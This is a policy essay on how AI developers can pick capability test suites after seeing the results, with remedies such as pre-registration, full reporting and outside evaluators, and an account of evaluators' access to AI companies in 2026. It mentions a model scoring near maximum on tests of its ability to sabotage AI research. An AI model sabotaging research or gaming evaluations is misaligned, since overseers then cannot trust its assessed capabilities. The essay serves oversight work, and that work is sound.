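A developer could do this without three complete suites, by scoring one set of runs in several ways or by changing the prompt or the number of attempts. A team that investigates every surprisingly high score for faults but accepts every low one will also end up with too many "below" verdicts, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

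A developer that names its test suite in advance can't choose one after seeing the results. It would register the tasks, elicitation method, scoring rule and cutoff before testing any version of the new model. A model right at the cutoff would then have a 50% chance of clearing it, however many other suites the developer had. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has a similar rule for banks, which must use their chosen rating agencies consistently and may not "cherry-pick" ratings.

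A registered suite can become outdated, which is why Anthropic does not name its tests in its policy. Registering a suite for each model would be more flexible than fixing one for years. Developers could add harder tests later, but they should not be able to drop a test because of its result. Registration also does not stop a developer from choosing a suite that has always been lenient, so a regulator would still have to check how high the suite's threshold is.

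Reporting every result lets a regulator apply its own rule to a split verdict, whichever result the developer prefers. But suppose the rule treats a model as above the threshold whenever any suite flags it. If each suite wrongly flags 10% of safe models and their errors are independent, five suites will wrongly flag 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of safe models. Developers would then have a reason to run fewer tests. It would be better if only the registered suites determined the verdict and other worrying results led to further investigation. The regulator would also need a way to discover tests that the developer did not report.

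A second suite run by an outside body is the strongest remedy if the developer cannot choose the body or suppress its verdict. It can help even if the outside team is less skilled at elicitation, as long as its verdict can add an alarm but not overrule one. If the developer's suite misses 20% of dangerous models and the outsider's misses 40%, with independent errors, the two together miss only 8% under the "either" rule, where one suite's alarm is enough. Under the "both" rule, where both suites must raise an alarm, they miss 52%, which is worse than using the developer's suite alone.

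These remedies work best together. Registration and full reporting are cheap enough to require for every model. An outside suite costs more, so a regulator might reserve it for models that score near the threshold and a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because a developer with a lenient suite will report few models near the threshold.

### Outside evaluators' access in late 2026

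Outside evaluators had much better access to AI companies by late 2026 than a few years earlier, but most of their work did not provide a second verdict on whether a model crossed the developer's own threshold. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these teams tested several areas, including cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. The teams apply their own methods, and OpenAI uses their results to supplement the tests under its own framework.

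For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies approved which private information it could disclose. The exercise assessed companies, not individual models, so it was not meant to check each verdict before a release.

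Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, assessed GPT-6 Astra in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. Argon scored above the human baselines and close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. Because these tests had become too easy, Apollo was less confident about the limits of Argon's ability, and access to the model could not make up for this.

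Anthropic gave the closest access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that the company was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

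Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are stronger than those of the exercise earlier in the year, when the companies approved each disclosure of private information.

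A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement would not work. He wrote that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block publication, which answers part of this criticism. However, the social ties remain, and the published terms do not oblige Anthropic to add safeguards if METR disagrees with a verdict.

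The METR team may be well placed to find test results that Anthropic has not reported, since it can use internal tools and talk to the people who run the tests. To provide a second verdict, it would also have to run its own test suite for the same threshold, with a cutoff it set beforehand.
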